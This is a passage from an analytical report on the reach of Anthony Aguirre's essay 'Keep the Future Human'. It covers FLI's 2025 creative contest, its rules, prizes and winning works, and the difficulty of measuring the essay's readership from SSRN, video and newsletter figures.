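The intended reader probably explains much of this. Van Beek's first heading is about protecting "the presidency" from out-of-control AI, and he writes of maintaining American "global dominance". He also proposes a council of religious leaders, run jointly with the White House Faith Office, to advise on AI. An international agency with power over American chips would have been hard to promote in the same document. FLI may have decided that the administration would accept parts of the programme more readily without Aguirre's essay attached, but neither Aguirre nor Van Beek says why it was left out.

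The recommendations are therefore evidence that FLI presented related ideas to the White House, but not that it presented the essay. It would be difficult to trace any influence even from the recommendations, because Van Beek's closing note allows the government to reuse their contents "without attribution".

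## How far did the essay reach, and what did the 2025 contest add?

Six months after the launch, FLI offered more than $100,000 in prizes for creative work based on *Keep the Future Human* and received more than 300 entries. The essay's own readership is much harder to measure. The most direct public figure is 1,354 SSRN downloads by June 2026, a count that began with the 2023 draft.

### How the contest worked

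FLI launched the contest on 3 September 2025, took entries from 1 to 30 November and scheduled the results for mid-December. People of any age, anywhere in the world, could enter alone or in a team. According to the Keep the Future Human contest page, an entry could be any kind of digital media that took no more than 20 minutes to watch, play or read, which meant about 3,500 words for written work. FLI's suggestions included a comic book, a plank for a political party's platform, a video game about running a society, and the diagrams the essay "should have had but didn't".

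Aguirre and colleagues at FLI judged the entries on three criteria. The first required entrants to show that they understood the essay and could help spread its ideas, including by motivating people to act on them. The other two were the quality of the work and how easily a wide range of people could find and enjoy it. The first criterion left little room for critics, so the number of entries measures effort more than agreement.

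Entrants also had to rate their use of AI from 0 ("not even spellcheck") to 10 (AI had produced everything). Aguirre had half-joked in the essay that such a standard should exist, and his contest had one by September.

FLI wanted the entries to find an audience, and it wrote several incentives into the rules:

- Entrants could attach a plan that named an audience, a publishing channel and a way of reaching people. The plan was optional, but a strong one improved an entry's score on the third criterion.
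- Prize-winners with particularly good plans might get a grant of $500 or more to promote their work.
- Anyone who brought in another entrant would get a $30 Amazon voucher, as long as the newcomer completed a sincere entry.
- Winners had to publish in the 48 hours before FLI announced the results. FLI would disqualify any entry that appeared online earlier.

The publication rule let FLI release the winning works together and direct its audience to them. Entrants who didn't win could publish whenever they liked, but without a grant.

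*When the Machines Remembered Us* (Adekoya, 2025) includes a story outline and a full distribution plan aimed at students, young professionals and policymakers in Africa, especially Nigeria. Adekoya budgeted $150 for promoting social media posts, $100 for visuals, $100 for an audio version, $75 for an online discussion and $75 for outreach through partner groups. This was a proposal for spending a grant, so it can't show how many people the story reached.

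The contest was also advertised to people who already knew about AI risk. *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, invited communicators, researchers and entrepreneurs to enter. Effective altruists look for the most useful ways of doing good, and many work on AI safety. The vouchers may have brought in newcomers, since FLI said referred entrants needed no knowledge of AI.

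### The prizes

FLI gave out more special prizes than it had advertised.

| Prize | Advertised | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | 5 at $10,000 | 5 |
| Runner-up | 10 at $5,000 | 10 |
| Special prize | Up to 5 at $2,500 | 9 |

The grand prizes and runner-up prizes come to $100,000. Five special prizes at $2,500 each would have raised the total to $112,500, and nine would raise it to $122,500. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), its December newsletter, puts the total only at "over $100,000", so FLI may have paid a different amount for each special prize. With the four extra awards, FLI owed paperbacks to the winners of 24 prizes instead of the planned 20.

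The 2025 contest drew about two-thirds more entries than a similar one the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran in 2024, but FLI also spent at least 40% more on prizes. The earlier contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, asked for educational works about the risks of superintelligence and had no set essay to read. It attracted more than 180 entries for $70,000 in main prizes. Prize money per entry was similar in both contests, at between $300 and $400.

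The 300 entries may not have come from 300 people, because some entrants worked in teams and the rules allowed several entries per person. Adekoya's plan, for example, covers both the story and a political platform. Still, FLI advised entrants to read the full essay first, and the contest probably gave it a few hundred unusually careful readers.

### What the winners made

The five grand-prize works use different parts of the essay. *The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a print-at-home board game for two players, who work together to contain an AGI by finding four "Solutions" before six "Consequences" occur. The numbers match the four measures Aguirre proposes and the six risk areas his project lists.

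Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game* puts the player in charge of AI policy in 2025 and 2026, with seven decisions to make on matters such as compute limits, liability and cooperation with other countries. Each decision changes the risk from AGI, public trust and international cooperation, and together the decisions lead to one of six endings. Kraeva makes public support part of the problem the player has to solve, whereas Aguirre starts his policy chapter by supposing that people already want to stop.

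Nick Shapiro's game *The Choice Before Us* takes its title from the essay's last chapter and puts players in charge of an AI start-up. Tempting business decisions lead to breakthroughs that help people, but they also make the company's systems more autonomous, general and intelligent, which brings them closer to AGI as Aguirre defines it.

Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* is a 3D animation about the race to build AGI. It covers the four measures and what viewers can do to help, a subject on which the essay's ending is vague. The last winner, Vaibhav Jain's short story *The Button*, is the furthest from the policy proposal. Its narrator, a safety researcher at a leading AI company, is helping to build AGI and is terrified that her company will succeed.

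Kraeva's game and the animation deal directly with the policy measures, which makes them useful to anyone who wants the proposal to spread as well as the warning.

FLI's announcement has no audience figures for any of the five. The 27-minute film that won the grand prize in 2024 has had more than 500,000 views, but one success from an earlier contest is a poor basis for estimating how many people played a printed board game or read a short story.

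Some of the other entries were for people unlikely to read a 62-page essay. *Popping the AI Barrier*, which won a special prize, is a set of four illustrated Instagram posts for younger audiences, especially women. The chapter titles play on pop songs, as in "AI too well", and the last slide has a discussion question for readers. The creators cite the essay correctly, with the date 5 March 2025.

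A song about Tool AI received an honourable mention. In *A song for a better future with AI*, the entrant who had the idea explains that people often present the choice as stopping AI completely or racing to AGI, and that the song was meant to make a third option attractive. The entrant had already argued for specialised tools in 2023 and was pleased to find Aguirre making a similar case. The entrant dates the essay to 2024, perhaps thinking of the draft from that September.

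Adekoya's story uses the essay's title without its proposal. "Keep the Future Human" is the name of a global movement, and 160 countries sign an agreement to make technology serve human dignity, but the outline has no limits on computing power. Its turning point comes when a global AI system called Athena begins to reason about human ethics, which people welcome. Aguirre would probably want to know how autonomous and capable Athena would be before agreeing that it should be built.

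### What the numbers measure

None of the public figures counts readers of the 2025 essay.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,354 SSRN downloads | Downloads of every version since November 2023 | Readers on the essay's own site and on arXiv |
| 5,735 SSRN abstract views | Visits to the paper's SSRN page | Whether visitors went on to read the paper |
| 70,000+ newsletter subscribers | People on FLI's mailing list in December 2025 | Whether they opened the email or followed a link |
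| 17 million YouTube views | FLI's whole channel in September 2025 | How many were for the essay's video |

The SSRN figures are the most specific. By June 2026, the entry for Aguirre's paper had been public for about 31 months, but it had included the 2025 essay for only the last 15. If people downloaded the paper at a steady rate, about 650 downloads were of the 2025 essay. The true number could be higher, because the launch publicity probably sent more people to the page, but it can't exceed the entry's total of 1,354. The entry had about one download for every four abstract views and ranked 36,761st among papers on SSRN.

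This count probably misses most readers, because FLI sent the public to the essay's own website. The site's cookie notice mentions anonymous statistics, so FLI may well have traffic figures, but the home page doesn't show any.

The arXiv page for Aguirre's paper doesn't show a download count either, but it links to Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and NASA ADS, which track citations. All four versions share one record, so a researcher would have to check the title and date in each reference to count citations of *Keep the Future Human* accurately.

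Video views are no easier to pin down. The Future of Life Institute's page for the launch video has no view count. The figure of 17 million comes from *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch, 2025), which compares how much viewing time AI safety videos give for the money. Abramovitch used the figure in an estimate for FLI's podcast, but a podcaster pointed out in the comments that it covered the whole channel, and Abramovitch agreed. The podcaster also said that about 12 million of the views came from three older videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and that the podcast itself had closer to one million. On these figures, the launch video and all of FLI's other videos shared about four million views, which is too loose an upper limit on the launch video's views to be much use.

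View counts are also a poor measure of how much people watched. Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it. The podcaster thought this was too generous for long interviews and reported an average of 12% for their own most popular ones. For FLI's 81-minute podcast episode about the essay, a third would be 27 minutes per viewer, and 12% would be less than 10. Someone who left after 10 minutes would have heard little about how governments could stop AGI. Channels can buy views through advertising, and those viewers may be less interested than people who chose the video.

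The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) mailing list is larger than any audience the essay is known to have had, but it covers many subjects. FLI reported more than 44,000 subscribers in March 2025 and more than 70,000 in December. The essay may have attracted some of the new subscribers, though FLI also published its AI Safety Index and campaigned on several new laws that year. FLI may not keep these figures up to date. In November 2026 its newsletter page gave the total as "40,000+" in one place and "70,000+" in another.

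### Who else used the essay or its title?

The clearest outside discussion is Project Liberty's *Should we slow the development of AI?* (2025), a newsletter issue from 25 March. Project Liberty is an organisation founded by the businessman Frank McCourt that wants to give people more control over their digital lives. Much of the issue covers Aguirre's case. It lists six areas of risk, including environmental damage and dangers close to the five in the executive summary, then explains Tool AI and all four measures.

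Project Liberty's writers also presented opposing arguments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further and argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths. The writers added that a country which limited its own AI might fall behind rivals that didn't. They didn't explain how Aguirre's plan for an international agency would address this objection, although that plan is the essay's answer to it.

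The newsletter's one-line descriptions of the four measures match the essay's home page almost word for word, and it omits Aguirre's numbers for the caps. The writers may have worked mainly from the short versions. They also called the essay "an initiative of the Future of Life Institute", although Aguirre stated that he was speaking for himself.

Project Liberty disclosed that FLI belongs to its alliance of partner organisations. The newsletter is good evidence that the argument reached another group's subscribers, but weaker evidence that it interested people with no connection to FLI.

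An article on the blog of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious groups into policy debates, has an even more misleading title: "Keep the Future Human: Future of Life Institute". The article, by the forum's director of communications, Marianna Richardson, is about a meeting FLI held in New Orleans in January 2026. Aguirre opened the meeting by arguing for AI as a tool and against a "race to replace" people. Participants then discussed jobs, democracy, privacy and human dignity, and the meeting ended with a document called the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

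Richardson's article has a similar theme but doesn't mention the essay or its four measures. It reports on a later FLI meeting and shouldn't count as a review or citation of the essay. At most, it shows the essay's title becoming a slogan for FLI's wider work.

### Aguirre's later writing

The essay's website later promoted Aguirre's newer work. In August 2026 its home page still had a banner announcing *Control Inversion* as his latest essay. *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent AI would absorb power instead of giving it to the people who built it. By then he had also written *A Better Path for AI*, a series that the Future of Life Institute discussed with him on its podcast and featured in its newsletter of 1 June 2026. The series extends his criticism to the races for people's attention and emotional attachment, and again argues for AI tools under human control.
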